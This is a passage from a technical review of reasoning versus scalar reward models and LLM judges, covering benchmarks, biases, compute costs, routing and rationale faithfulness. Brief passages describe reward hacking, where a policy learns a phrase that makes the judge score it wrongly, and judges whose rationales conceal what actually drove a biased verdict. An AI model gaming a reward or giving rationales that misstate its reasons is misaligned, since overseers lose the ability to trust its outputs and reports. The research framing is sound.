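The reasoning model may have done better partly because it lost less of the original Llama's ability in training. The original Llama beat the direct model on RewardBench's reasoning section, even though the direct model had trained on maths and code. The reasoning model's DPO loss keeps it close to a frozen copy of its starting model, while the direct model's loss has no such term. Reasoning also does not guarantee transfer, since the version trained on hinted rationales did poorly on RewardBench.

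Later work also suggests that the output head and the reasoning each help. *GRAM* (2025) found that generative models that give a verdict without a rationale generalised better than scalar models. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) instead gave a scalar head reasoning as input. The resulting model transferred better than either an ordinary scalar model or a generative one, and averaged 82.8% on RM-Bench.

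### Think-RM and longer reasoning

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, tested whether thousands of words of reasoning transfer better than a short critique. Their recipe has four steps:

1. QwQ-32B judges each of 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference ten times.
2. The longest rationale with the right verdict goes into the training set. Pairs with no right verdict drop out, which leaves about 6,000.
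3. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learns to imitate these rationales.
4. GRPO trains it further, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

Long rationales tend to contain second thoughts and alternative approaches, which the researchers wanted the model to learn. Training on the shortest correct rationales gave lower accuracy on every benchmark.

Three other judges were trained on the same pairs: a scalar model, one that writes short rationales like the human annotators', and one that imitates the explanations QwQ gives after its internal reasoning. HelpSteer2 is the familiar data, HelpSteer3 differs somewhat from it, and the other two benchmarks differ more.

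| Judge | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| Short rationales, human | 81.0% | 72.0% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| Short rationales, from QwQ | 76.1% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 67.5% |
| Think-RM | 81.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 75.1% |

Judges with short rationales did no better than the scalar model on RM-Bench, and averaging 16 verdicts raised their scores by at most one point. One of these judges learned from QwQ, which was also Think-RM's teacher, so Think-RM's lead probably comes from its long reasoning and not just from QwQ's knowledge. Think-RM's abstract reports an 8% gain on RM-Bench, but the table shows a lead of 6.8 points over the scalar model.

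Think-RM's lead over the scalar model varies widely by domain. On RM-Bench, it scored 12.8 points higher in maths, 5.3 in chat, 3.2 in safety and only 0.8 in code. On HelpSteer3, it led by 7.4 points in code, had no lead on general requests, and was slightly behind on multilingual and science prompts.

Reinforcement learning added little to the transfer. Imitation alone gave 75.2% on RM-Bench, and GRPO mainly shortened the rationales, from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800. The comparison also favours reasoning because 6,000 pairs is very few for a scalar model. Trained on far more data, the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3 does better than Think-RM on RM-Bench.

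### From choosing a winner to giving a score

A judge trained to pick winners may not know by how much they win. Tchuindjo and Khattab (2026), in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, tested this with the 14B RM-R1. The task was to compare two answers from systems that look up documents, on a scale from −2 to 2. Each correct score was the average of three people's ratings. They converted RM-R1's choice into a score with

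score = 4σ(log p(A) − log p(B)) − 2

where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities of its two possible verdicts. The table's error is the squared error divided by that of always predicting the average, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement. Agreement, measured by the concordance correlation coefficient, is 1 for perfect scores and 0 for constant ones.

| Model | Error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
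| RM-R1-14B | 5.66 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5, basic prompt | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1, basic prompt | 2.18 | 0.47 |
| NeoBERT, 500 examples | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| NeoBERT, 1,500 examples | 0.60 | 0.66 |

NeoBERT, a text encoder with 250 million parameters, learned almost nothing with 500 labelled examples. With 1,500 (500 of them for validation), it did far better than the much larger reasoning models.

Tchuindjo and Khattab blame RM-R1's training objective. After its rationale, the model typically gives one verdict a probability above 0.95. At 0.95 the formula returns 1.8, even if people rated that answer only 0.5 better. This explains the large error, but not why RM-R1 picked the better answer only 55.7% of the time, which rescaling its scores wouldn't change. Good results on RewardBench don't guarantee good graded scores, so a builder who needs them should test for them directly.

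### Other languages and other preferences

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that prompted judges gave inconsistent verdicts on the same material in different languages, and did especially badly in languages with little training data. Think-RM's multilingual result provides no evidence that longer reasoning fixes this.

*RMGAP* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general advantage for reasoning or generative models. It tested 24 reward models on diverse preferences in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and reworded the prompts. The best model chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs. Scalar models offered the best balance of accuracy and consistency, while generative ones got much worse on writing.

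### Style that points the wrong way

RM-Bench sorts its nine pairings of style into easy, normal and hard:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a model relying on length or Markdown does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones. In chat, the concise correct responses average 40 tokens, while the incorrect ones with Markdown average 489.

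In the original results from Liu and colleagues, Skywork's 8B model from 2024 did especially badly on hard maths (28.4%) and hard code (30.7%). The highest overall hard score of any top-20 model with a numerical head was 56.1%.

The overall RM-Bench score is the average of easy, normal and hard. Since neither of the first two can exceed 100%, it sets a minimum for the third:

hard ≥ 3 × average − 200

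The table applies this to newer models, including the one in *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025). They selected training rationales to which the model itself assigned high probability.

| Model | Kind | Average | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B (2024) | Scalar | 70.1% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 82.6% | at least 47.8% |
| RM-R1-32B | Reasoning | 83.9% | at least 51.7% |
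| ReasonGRM-32B | Reasoning | 86.3% | at least 58.9% |
| F/S-RM-8B | Reasoning | 88.2% | at least 64.6% |

ReasonGRM and F/S-RM must therefore do better on hard comparisons than the 2024 models with numerical heads. The minimums aren't enough to determine how the two models compare with Skywork-Reward-V2, whose true hard score may be much higher than 47.8%.

A model can also get a higher hard score by solving more problems, even if style affects it just as much. The gap between its easy and hard scores is a better measure of style's effect. That gap was 42.4 points for the 2024 Skywork model and is at most 35.4 for F/S-RM. SOLAR-10.7B, a DPO-trained model, scored higher on hard (69.4%) than on easy (57.5%), so it apparently preferred plainer responses.

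### Order and length

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, separated such biases from ordinary mistakes. They took pairs of responses that a judge had ranked correctly, added a misleading cue, and counted how many verdicts became wrong. To test for length bias, they used a language model to make the worse response wordier and the better one terser. To test for order bias, they moved the better response from first place to second.

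| Judge | Length | Formatting | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B, scalar | 12.5% | 22.2% | Not applicable |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning reduces bias. Their figures support this for position bias but not for length bias, which Kimi K2, a non-reasoning model, resisted better than two of the three reasoning models. The scalar Skywork model resisted length bias about as well as the best reasoning model, and it has no position bias because it scores each response separately. Good preference data seems to work at least as well as reasoning against length bias.

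These models differ in many other ways, so switching reasoning on and off in one model is a fairer test. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* did this with small Qwen3 models and found that reasoning made verdicts more consistent for every bias tested, including order and length. When length was the cue, verdicts without reasoning were consistent only 73.9% of the time.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the opposite for order effects. It asked four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to choose between economic options, with and without writing an explanation first. With an explanation, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2, while for Qwen3 it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. Choosing between economic options isn't the same as judging responses, but the result is a good reason to run a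 small pairwise judge with the responses in both orders, even if it reasons before choosing.

A rationale can also make a biased verdict look well founded. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled responses as new (2025) or old (1950) and then swapped the labels. On a creative writing dataset, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points towards whichever response had the "new" label. The judges' explanations cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead of the label.

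### Fixed tests and a policy in training

All these tests use responses written in advance, so a rare weakness in the judge barely affects its measured accuracy. If one response in 500 contains a phrase that makes the judge score it wrongly, accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. But reward hacking can begin when a policy in training learns to write that phrase every time.

Fixed tests still have some predictive value. Liu and colleagues compared four scalar reward models and the policies trained with them. The reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced policies that depended less on style. Across tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy performance was 0.55, but with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.07).

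Think-RM shows why a good RM-Bench score isn't enough. Hong and colleagues trained policies with several of their judges and had GPT-4 compare the results on AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday requests. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer responses.

| Judge used in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | 24.5% | – |
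| Scalar | 33.1% | 27.5% | +0.2% |
| Short rationales, human | 40.3% | 31.9% | +6% |
| Think-RM | 47.2% | 31.6% | +24% |

Think-RM's policy won far more often than the one trained with short rationales, but the lead disappeared when the comparison controlled for length. The scalar judge also used a different training method, with a score for each response instead of pairwise preferences, so the judge alone may not explain its lower result.

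## What reasoning costs and how to spend less

Think-RM generates about 1,800 tokens to compare two responses, while a scalar model generates none. Whether the rationale is worth generating depends partly on what else the same compute could do. On maths problems, it could generate more solutions, which is usually the better use of compute when little is available.

### Counting operations

A language model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for every token it reads or writes. A judge that reads n tokens and then writes a rationale of T tokens therefore needs about

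2P × (n + T) operations

For a scalar model, T is 0. Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters and the prompt and response total 1,000 tokens. One pass then takes 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. Adding a 1,000-token rationale doubles this, and voting over ten such rationales takes eleven times as many operations as the original pass.

The difference in time is far larger. A model can read 1,000 tokens at once, but it writes them one by one, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each new token. Wu and colleagues timed the 8B F/S-RM at 0.12 seconds for a verdict without a rationale and 27 seconds with one, which is 230 times as long. A server that handles many judgments together spends less time per judgment on fetching, because one fetch serves all of them, but each verdict still comes only after its whole rationale.

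In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, from April 2025, Singhi and colleagues use a simpler unit, the cost of writing one solution. Choosing among S solutions with V rationales for each then costs

C = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a rationale divided by the length of a solution. The formula assumes that the solver and the verifier are the same size, and it leaves out the cost of reading. Their solver could write up to 1,024 tokens and their trained verifier up to 2,048, so they set λ to 2. With four solutions and 32 rationales for each, the cost is

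C = 4 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 260

Self-consistency has no rationales, so V is 0 and the same 260 units pay for 260 solutions.

### More solutions or more checking

Earlier papers usually compared verifiers with self-consistency at the same number of solutions. Singhi and colleagues first did the same, using Llama 3.1 8B on 128 problems from MATH. With 32 rationales per solution, the verifier matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. But generating and verifying each solution took 65 times as much compute as generating it alone, so the verifier used about 16 times as much compute overall.

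Fewer rationales per solution make verification cheaper. Across all the settings they tried, the verifier needed 8 times the compute of self-consistency to match it. To beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8%, it needed 128 times the compute. They then repeated the comparison with other models and tests:

| Model, as solver and verifier | Test | Compute to match self-consistency | Gain over its best result | Compute for that gain |
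|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double | 256 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | GPQA | – | 2.5% | 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

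Some of these gains amount to very few questions. The GPQA test had 64, so a 2.5% gain is fewer than two questions. The consistent pattern across models is more convincing than any single row. The exact multiples will differ for newer models.

A made-up example shows why the better method depends on the budget. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right answer. Four solutions include a right one only 19% of the time, so the verifier usually has no right answer to pick, however many rationales it writes. Among 260 solutions, at least one is almost certainly right, and self-consistency will probably return the right answer if every wrong answer is clearly rarer. But if one wrong answer turns up in 8% of attempts, self-consistency tends to return that answer, and more solutions make this more likely, whereas a good verifier can still pick out the rarer right answer.

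This fits the results of Singhi and colleagues, who found that self-consistency stopped improving at around 128 solutions and that the verifier's advantage appeared only at larger budgets. The advantage was greatest on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH. A relative gain of 30% would, for example, raise accuracy from 40% to 52%.

Self-consistency also needs short final answers that a program can count. It can't choose between essays or proofs, so for those a scalar model is the low-compute alternative to a reasoning judge.

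### Dividing the budget

A developer who does use a reasoning verifier has to decide how much of the budget goes to solutions and how much to rationales. Singhi and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 of each on MATH, found the best split at every budget and fitted two curves:

best S ∝ C^0.57

best V ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the compute, the best number of solutions grows 3.7 times and the best number of rationales per solution grows 2.5 times. The paper's advice that solutions should grow "1.5–2× faster" refers to the exponents (0.57 / 0.39 is about 1.5), not the numbers of solutions and rationales. Suppose a developer gets the best results from 16 solutions with 8 rationales each, which uses 272 units of compute. With roughly ten times as much, the curves suggest about 59 solutions with 20 rationales each.

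The quality of the verifier also affects how much compute is needed. To reach the same accuracy, the Llama model trained to verify needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt. Its training rationales came from GPT-4o, which could see the correct solutions. For anyone who plans to verify many solutions, training the verifier is probably the first way to reduce compute to consider.

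### Using a small scalar verifier instead

In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches with a third, a scalar verifier. They tested mainly on AIME 2025, using DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B as the solver. The generative verifier was Heimdall, the 32B model that Shi and Jin trained by reinforcement learning. The scalar verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 11,400 groups of right and wrong solutions.

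The table gives the average cost for one problem with 32 solutions. The operations for two rationales are double those for one.

| Step | Model size | Operations | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 32 solutions | 32B | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 s |
| Score them with the scalar verifier | 1.5B | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 s |
| Write one rationale for each | 32B | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Write two rationales for each | 32B | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 s |

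Checking every solution once with Heimdall takes 76 times as many operations as scoring it with the scalar verifier. Much of the difference comes from Heimdall having about 21 times as many parameters. If compute scales with size, a 1.5B verifier that wrote equally long rationales would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 3.6 times as many as the scalar one. That would add 7% to the compute used to generate the solutions, compared with 155% for Heimdall. Khalifa and colleagues trained a reasoning verifier of this size, but Montgomery and colleagues didn't test one, so their results can't separate the compute needed for reasoning from the compute added by using a large judge.

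Used alone, the scalar verifier was a poor substitute for counting answers. With 32 solutions on AIME 2025, best-of-N scored 60.8% and self-consistency 66.6%. As the number of solutions grows, so does the chance that one of the wrong ones gets a very high score. Montgomery and colleagues therefore combined the scores with the counts. Adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer gave 68.8%. A method called pessimistic verification, which Shi and Jin also used, gave 69.1%. It rates each answer by

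average score − α × ln N / (n + 1)

where N is the number of solutions, n is the number that end in this answer, and α is 0.5. Suppose 20 of 32 solutions end in 12, with an average score of 0.60, and a single solution ends in 15, with a score of 0.95. Then

rating of 12 = 0.60 − 0.5 × 3.47 / 21 = 0.52

rating of 15 = 0.95 − 0.5 × 3.47 / 2 = 0.08

Best-of-N would return 15 if no other solution scored above 0.95, while the pessimistic rule returns 12.

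The scalar verifier improved self-consistency's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points with 2% more computation. On GPQA, whose science questions are unlike the verifier's maths training data, it improved accuracy by 2.1 points.

### Where generative verification starts to win

The scalar method was more accurate up to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, and Heimdall with two rationales per solution was more accurate above that. Based on the compute figures in the table, 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations are enough for about 34 solutions with scalar scores, or for eight or nine solutions with two rationales each. With one rationale per solution, Heimdall was never more accurate than the scalar method, even with 128 solutions.

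The scalar method was ahead at time budgets up to 22.5 minutes per problem. The lead of up to 15.3 points over generative verification reported in the paper's abstract was at a budget of 13.8 minutes (828 seconds). Writing one solution and two rationales for it takes 825 seconds, and two solutions with two rationales each take 835, so at that budget Heimdall, the generative verifier, has almost nothing to choose between, while the scalar method has time for 16 solutions. At 15.7 minutes, enough for about four solutions with rationales, the lead was down to 2.8 points.

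These timings also show the benefit of running several generations at once. One solution took 273 seconds and four took 288, so the extra three added only 15 seconds. From eight solutions upwards, doubling the number nearly doubled the time. On hardware with spare capacity, a few extra solutions or rationales may add very little time, even though they require more operations.

### Reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain

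The other way to save compute is to skip the rationale where it is unlikely to change the verdict. F/S-RM, which was designed for this, always starts in a quick mode that gives a probability for A and one for B. If the model is confident, the more probable letter is the verdict; otherwise, it writes a rationale.

Wu and colleagues measure confidence in two ways:

gap = |p(A) − p(B)|

sharpness = average of −log p over the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B

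Sharpness is high when the model gives almost no probability to other words. A token with a probability of one in a million contributes 13.8, and one with a probability of one in ten million contributes 16.1. The 8B model's thresholds are the averages over training pairs it judged correctly, 0.642 for the gap and 15.1 for sharpness. If p(A) is 0.85 and p(B) is 0.15, the gap is 0.70. With a sharpness of 16, the model would count as confident by both measures.

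The rule is worth checking before implementation. As printed, it starts a rationale only if both values are below their thresholds. With the same thresholds, using either measure alone would then produce more reasoning than using both, but in the results it produces less. This fits a rule that skips the rationale only if both values are high.

The next table compares this routing with reasoning about every pair, using the 8B model. Wu and colleagues timed one pair at a time on an A100 GPU.

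| Benchmark | Accuracy with routing | Always reasoning | Tokens saved | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.0% | 91.9% | 39.1% | 11.9 s instead of 21.2 s |
| RM-Bench | 87.9% | 88.2% | 22.3% | 16.3 s instead of 25.1 s |
| JudgeBench | 73.0% | 72.4% | 6.2% | 29.0 s instead of 32.1 s |
| Average | 84.3% | 84.2% | 22.5% | 19.1 s instead of 26.1 s |

Routing hardly changes accuracy, and it saves the most tokens where reasoning helps least. On RM-Bench, it saved 54% of the tokens on safety and 32% on chat, but only 21% on code and 14% on maths. A developer whose prompts are mostly hard maths should expect to save little.

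Using only the gap saved 41% of the tokens on average, nearly twice as many as the combined rule, and scored 84.1%. Wu and colleagues prefer the combined rule because it stays closer to the accuracy of full reasoning, but the difference is only about 0.2 points, so using the gap alone seems better. The 4B model gave much the same result, saving 42% of the tokens and losing 0.2 points.

### How routing goes wrong

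Routing can fail when the model reasons about an easy pair, which wastes tokens and may even lead it to change a correct verdict. It can also fail when the model skips the rationale on a pair it has misjudged, because then it gives a confident wrong answer with no other sign of the error.

Wu and colleagues counted the second kind of error for the 8B model. The model skipped the rationale on 5,687 of 14,632 test pairs, and 214 of those verdicts were wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of them, because the reasoning mode also misjudged the other 150. On the remaining pairs, reasoning corrected 1,459 wrong first verdicts, so the router caught 95.8% of the errors that reasoning could fix.

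That percentage may be slightly too high, because another table in the paper lists 1,803 fixable errors instead of the 1,523 used here. Even with the higher count, the router would have missed at most 214 errors, so it would have caught at least 88%.

In principle, better routing could still raise accuracy. If the model always used whichever mode gave the right verdict, it would score 90.3% on JudgeBench instead of 73.0%. But no real router could reach that figure, because part of it is due to luck. If two judges each guessed at random between two responses, at least one would be right 75% of the time.

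A router built from two separate models can fail more systematically. Wu and colleagues also report scores for a system by Zhenghao Xu and others (2026), in which a scalar model built on Llama 3.1 8B passes its uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1. On RM-Bench, this system scored 93.6% on the easy comparisons and 65.3% on the hard ones, while F/S-RM with routing scored 89.0% and 87.0%. The scalar model probably prefers many of the long, well-formatted wrong responses with high confidence, so it doesn't pass those pairs to the stronger judge.

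Errors caused by skipping the rationale may not show up in overall accuracy, because most skipped pairs are easy. To find them, a developer can take a few hundred labelled pairs on which the model skipped the rationale, make it reason about them, and look at what the corrected pairs have in common. In Wu and colleagues' test, reasoning would have fixed an error in about one in 90 skipped pairs. At that rate, 500 pairs would contain five or six such errors.

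### Reasoning only when quick answers disagree

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, present E-GRM, which uses disagreement instead of token probabilities. This suits developers who can't see the probabilities. The model gives five quick answers without a rationale, and

consensus = number of times the most common answer appears / 5

If at least four of the five agree, the consensus is 0.8 or more and the model returns that answer. Otherwise, it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

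On MATH, 58% of the problems passed the consensus test. The table shows the effect of each part for the 14B model:

| Version | Accuracy | Operations (trillions) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-GRM | 78.4% | 15.7 | 2.2 s |
| Reasons about every problem | 75.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 s |
| Majority vote instead of the scoring model | 72.8% | 15.9 | 2.2 s |
| Neither part | 69.1% | 23.7 | 3.6 s |

Routing cut the number of operations by 33% and the time by 35%. Xue and colleagues report reductions of 49% and 62%, but 49% is how many more operations the version without routing uses, and the 62% doesn't match the times in the table. They don't say how many tokens routing saved.

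I would treat these results with caution for two other reasons. The same accuracy, 78.4%, appears for the 7B model on MATH and for E-GRM on a separate set of 500 problems, which would be quite a coincidence. The MATH experiment also seems to test how well the model solves problems, not how well it judges other models' solutions. On the judging benchmarks, the 32B version scored 91.5% on RewardBench and 79.2% on RM-Bench, almost the same as the 32B RM-R1 model built on Qwen2.5 Instruct, but there are no cost figures for those tests.

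Agreement is also weaker evidence for a verdict than for the answer to a maths problem. Five random guesses at a number will almost never match. But if a judge guesses between A and B five times, a consensus test that requires at least four matching verdicts will accept the result 37.5% of the time (12 of the 32 possible outcomes). Requiring all five to agree reduces this to 6%.

A bias shared by all the quick verdicts is harder to detect. If the model is biased towards longer responses, all five verdicts may favour the longer one, and the pair passes the test without the model writing a rationale. Xue and colleagues don't report how often a unanimous verdict was wrong, so a developer would need to measure this on labelled examples.

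### Writing shorter rationales

Halving the length of a rationale halves the compute needed to write it, regardless of routing. The clearest example so far is Think-RM, whose rationales became 44% shorter during reinforcement learning with almost no loss of accuracy, even though the reward didn't penalise length.

Think-RM was less accurate when it imitated short rationales from the start, so it seems safer to let a model learn full rationales first and then shorten them, checking accuracy regularly.

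The content of the rationale also affects how many tokens a judge uses. In the Mix-GRM experiments, deep rationales averaged 15% fewer tokens than broad ones, and after reinforcement learning they were at least as accurate on both kinds of task. A judge that checks maths or code may be able to leave out general remarks about tone and structure without losing accuracy.

### Training a cheaper model on the verdicts

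A developer can also run a reasoning judge once, in advance, on a large set of responses and train a scalar model on the verdicts. At F/S-RM's speed of 26 seconds per pair, judging 100,000 pairs one at a time would take about 30 days on one GPU, though running many together would shorten this considerably. The same model needs a little over three hours for 100,000 verdicts without rationales, and a scalar model of that size should take a similar amount of time. The initial computation is worthwhile if the scalar model will later judge far more than 100,000 pairs.

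Training a model to reason doesn't by itself improve its quick verdicts. F/S-RM uses the same weights to judge with and without a rationale, but reinforcement learning on rationales only raised its average accuracy without one from 77.4% to 77.6%. The 32B RM-R1 also gained little from learning rationales when its later training used verdicts alone. A model that judges without reasoning probably has to learn from a large number of new verdicts.

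Two models from earlier sections suggest that this can work. Su and colleagues' 7B verifier was trained on a 72B model's verdicts, although it is given reference answers, which make the job easier. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on preference pairs that language models had helped to check. The next table repeats the earlier comparison of Skywork-Reward-V2's 8B version with F/S-RM and adds the results with routing. Accuracy is the average over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

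| Judge | Accuracy | Rationale tokens, compared with always reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM, never reasoning | 77.6% | None |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 83.2% | None |
| F/S-RM, routing by the gap alone | 84.1% | 41% fewer |
| F/S-RM, routing by both measures | 84.3% | 22.5% fewer |
| F/S-RM, always reasoning | 84.2% | – |

The scalar model is clearly the most compute-efficient at judging time, since reasoning about every pair adds only one point. However, it needed far more training examples and does worse on RM-Bench. A scalar model trained on a reasoning judge's verdicts will also learn that judge's mistakes. If 12% of the verdicts are wrong, as they were for F/S-RM on RM-Bench, then 12% of the training labels are wrong too, and the errors are harder to understand without the rationales.

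## Checking whether the rationale supports and drives the verdict

Reading a judge's rationales can show why it makes mistakes only if the rationales are connected to its verdicts. Researchers call such rationales faithful, but the word covers at least four properties, and a rationale can have some without the others.

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a correct verdict with a faulty rationale. A question asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A divides by 3.00 × 10⁸ metres per second, gets 23,833 seconds and correctly answers 6.62 hours. Response B tries to convert the speed of light to metres per hour, but divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying and gets about five minutes. The judge, Qwen3-8B, correctly picks A, but its rationale describes B's five minutes as "factually correct" and bases the preference mainly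 on A's presentation and use of the standard rounded value for the speed of light.

| Property | Test | Result for this judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The rationale implies the verdict | Hide the verdict and have a reader infer it from the rationale | Passes: the points it makes favour A |
| Its claims are true | Check each claim against the responses and the facts | Fails: five minutes is wrong |
| It includes the reasons people had | Compare it with reasons that people wrote down | Probably fails: it misses the error that decides the question |
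| Changing it would change the verdict | Cut or alter the rationale and ask for the verdict again | Unknown without the experiment |

### Inferring the verdict from the rationale

For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Annotators chose A, B or a tie on five criteria, such as truthfulness and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve prompted judges then did the same. The researchers used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to see which verdict each judge's rationale implied.

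When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the NLI model found that the rationale implied the judge's verdict in 65.8% of cases and the human label in only about 18%. In a smaller sample, people who saw only the rationale recovered the judge's wrong verdict 87% of the time and the human label 2% of the time. The NLI model's figures for the same rationales were 70% and 14%, so it seems to understate how often rationales support the judge's wrong verdicts.

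A match between rationale and verdict is therefore a poor filter for errors. If a developer discarded every judgment in that sample whose rationale didn't clearly support its verdict, at least 87% of the wrong verdicts would remain. (Some of them may be defensible, since each label comes from one annotator, with a later review.)

A rationale can also strongly support its verdict without covering the annotators' reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales implied its verdicts most often, at 86.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's did so only 70.9% of the time, but covered slightly more of the annotators' reasoning.

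Judges sometimes ignore their own arguments. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict, with the option of saying that the evidence conflicted. When a judge took one side on a claim with conflicting evidence, its own list usually included evidence for the other side. This was less common for the two open-weight judges, at 47% and 35% of these cases.

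### Comparing the judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, measures how many of the human reasons a judge finds. The researchers call this rationale consistency. They started from HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their preferences in writing, and calculated the score as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits each human explanation into atomic reasons, which make one concrete point each. It drops generic remarks and repetitions, and only pairs with three to seven reasons stay in the test.
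2. The judge lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model matches the human reasons with the judge's and grades each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can appear in only one match, so a single broad remark can't count for several human points.
4. The score for a pair is the sum of the grades divided by the number of human reasons. Rationale consistency is the average over all pairs.

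In one example, a user wants short ads for a product called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The annotator preferred response B and made four points. Response A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the 100-character limit, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked B. o3's rationale included three of the four points and scored 0.75. o3-mini's rationale scored 0 because it praised B's emoji, labels and heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length of the ads.

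The same gap appeared across the whole test. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but scored well below it on rationale consistency. The best of the 19 models scored only around 0.4.

The measure looks fairly stable. Replacing the matching model with DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed the scores (R² = 0.983), and the models ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators. But a low score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad, because the judge may have found a real fault that the annotator didn't mention. A judge that gives only five reasons also can't score above 5/7 (0.71) on a pair with seven human reasons.

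The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that elsewhere usually means that a model hides its real aims. Rationale consistency measures agreement with people, so it provides no evidence of hidden aims.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

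The Qwen team's remedy is to multiply two rewards:

R = R_verdict × R_reasons

R_verdict is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_reasons is the average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list. At each position with a match, it takes the share of reasons so far that match, adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match. Then

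R_reasons = (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

If the matches come fourth and fifth instead, the reward is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. A right verdict with no matching reasons earns 0, just like a wrong one. This is stricter than *EnGRICH*, where any well-formed right verdict earns at least 1.

The table compares this reward with one for verdicts alone, using the same training procedure.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
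|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

According to the paper, both models gained more than 7% on JudgeBench. The smaller model gained 9.1 percentage points and the larger one 6.3, so the larger model's gain exceeds 7% only in relative terms. Both are large improvements for a change in the reward alone. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 but only to 0.25 on creative writing, so the improvement in reasons transferred less well than the improvement in accuracy.

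When the model was rewarded only for its reasons, it learned to give verdicts that contradicted them, because wrong verdicts carried no penalty. This is further evidence that finding people's reasons and drawing the right conclusion from them are separate skills.
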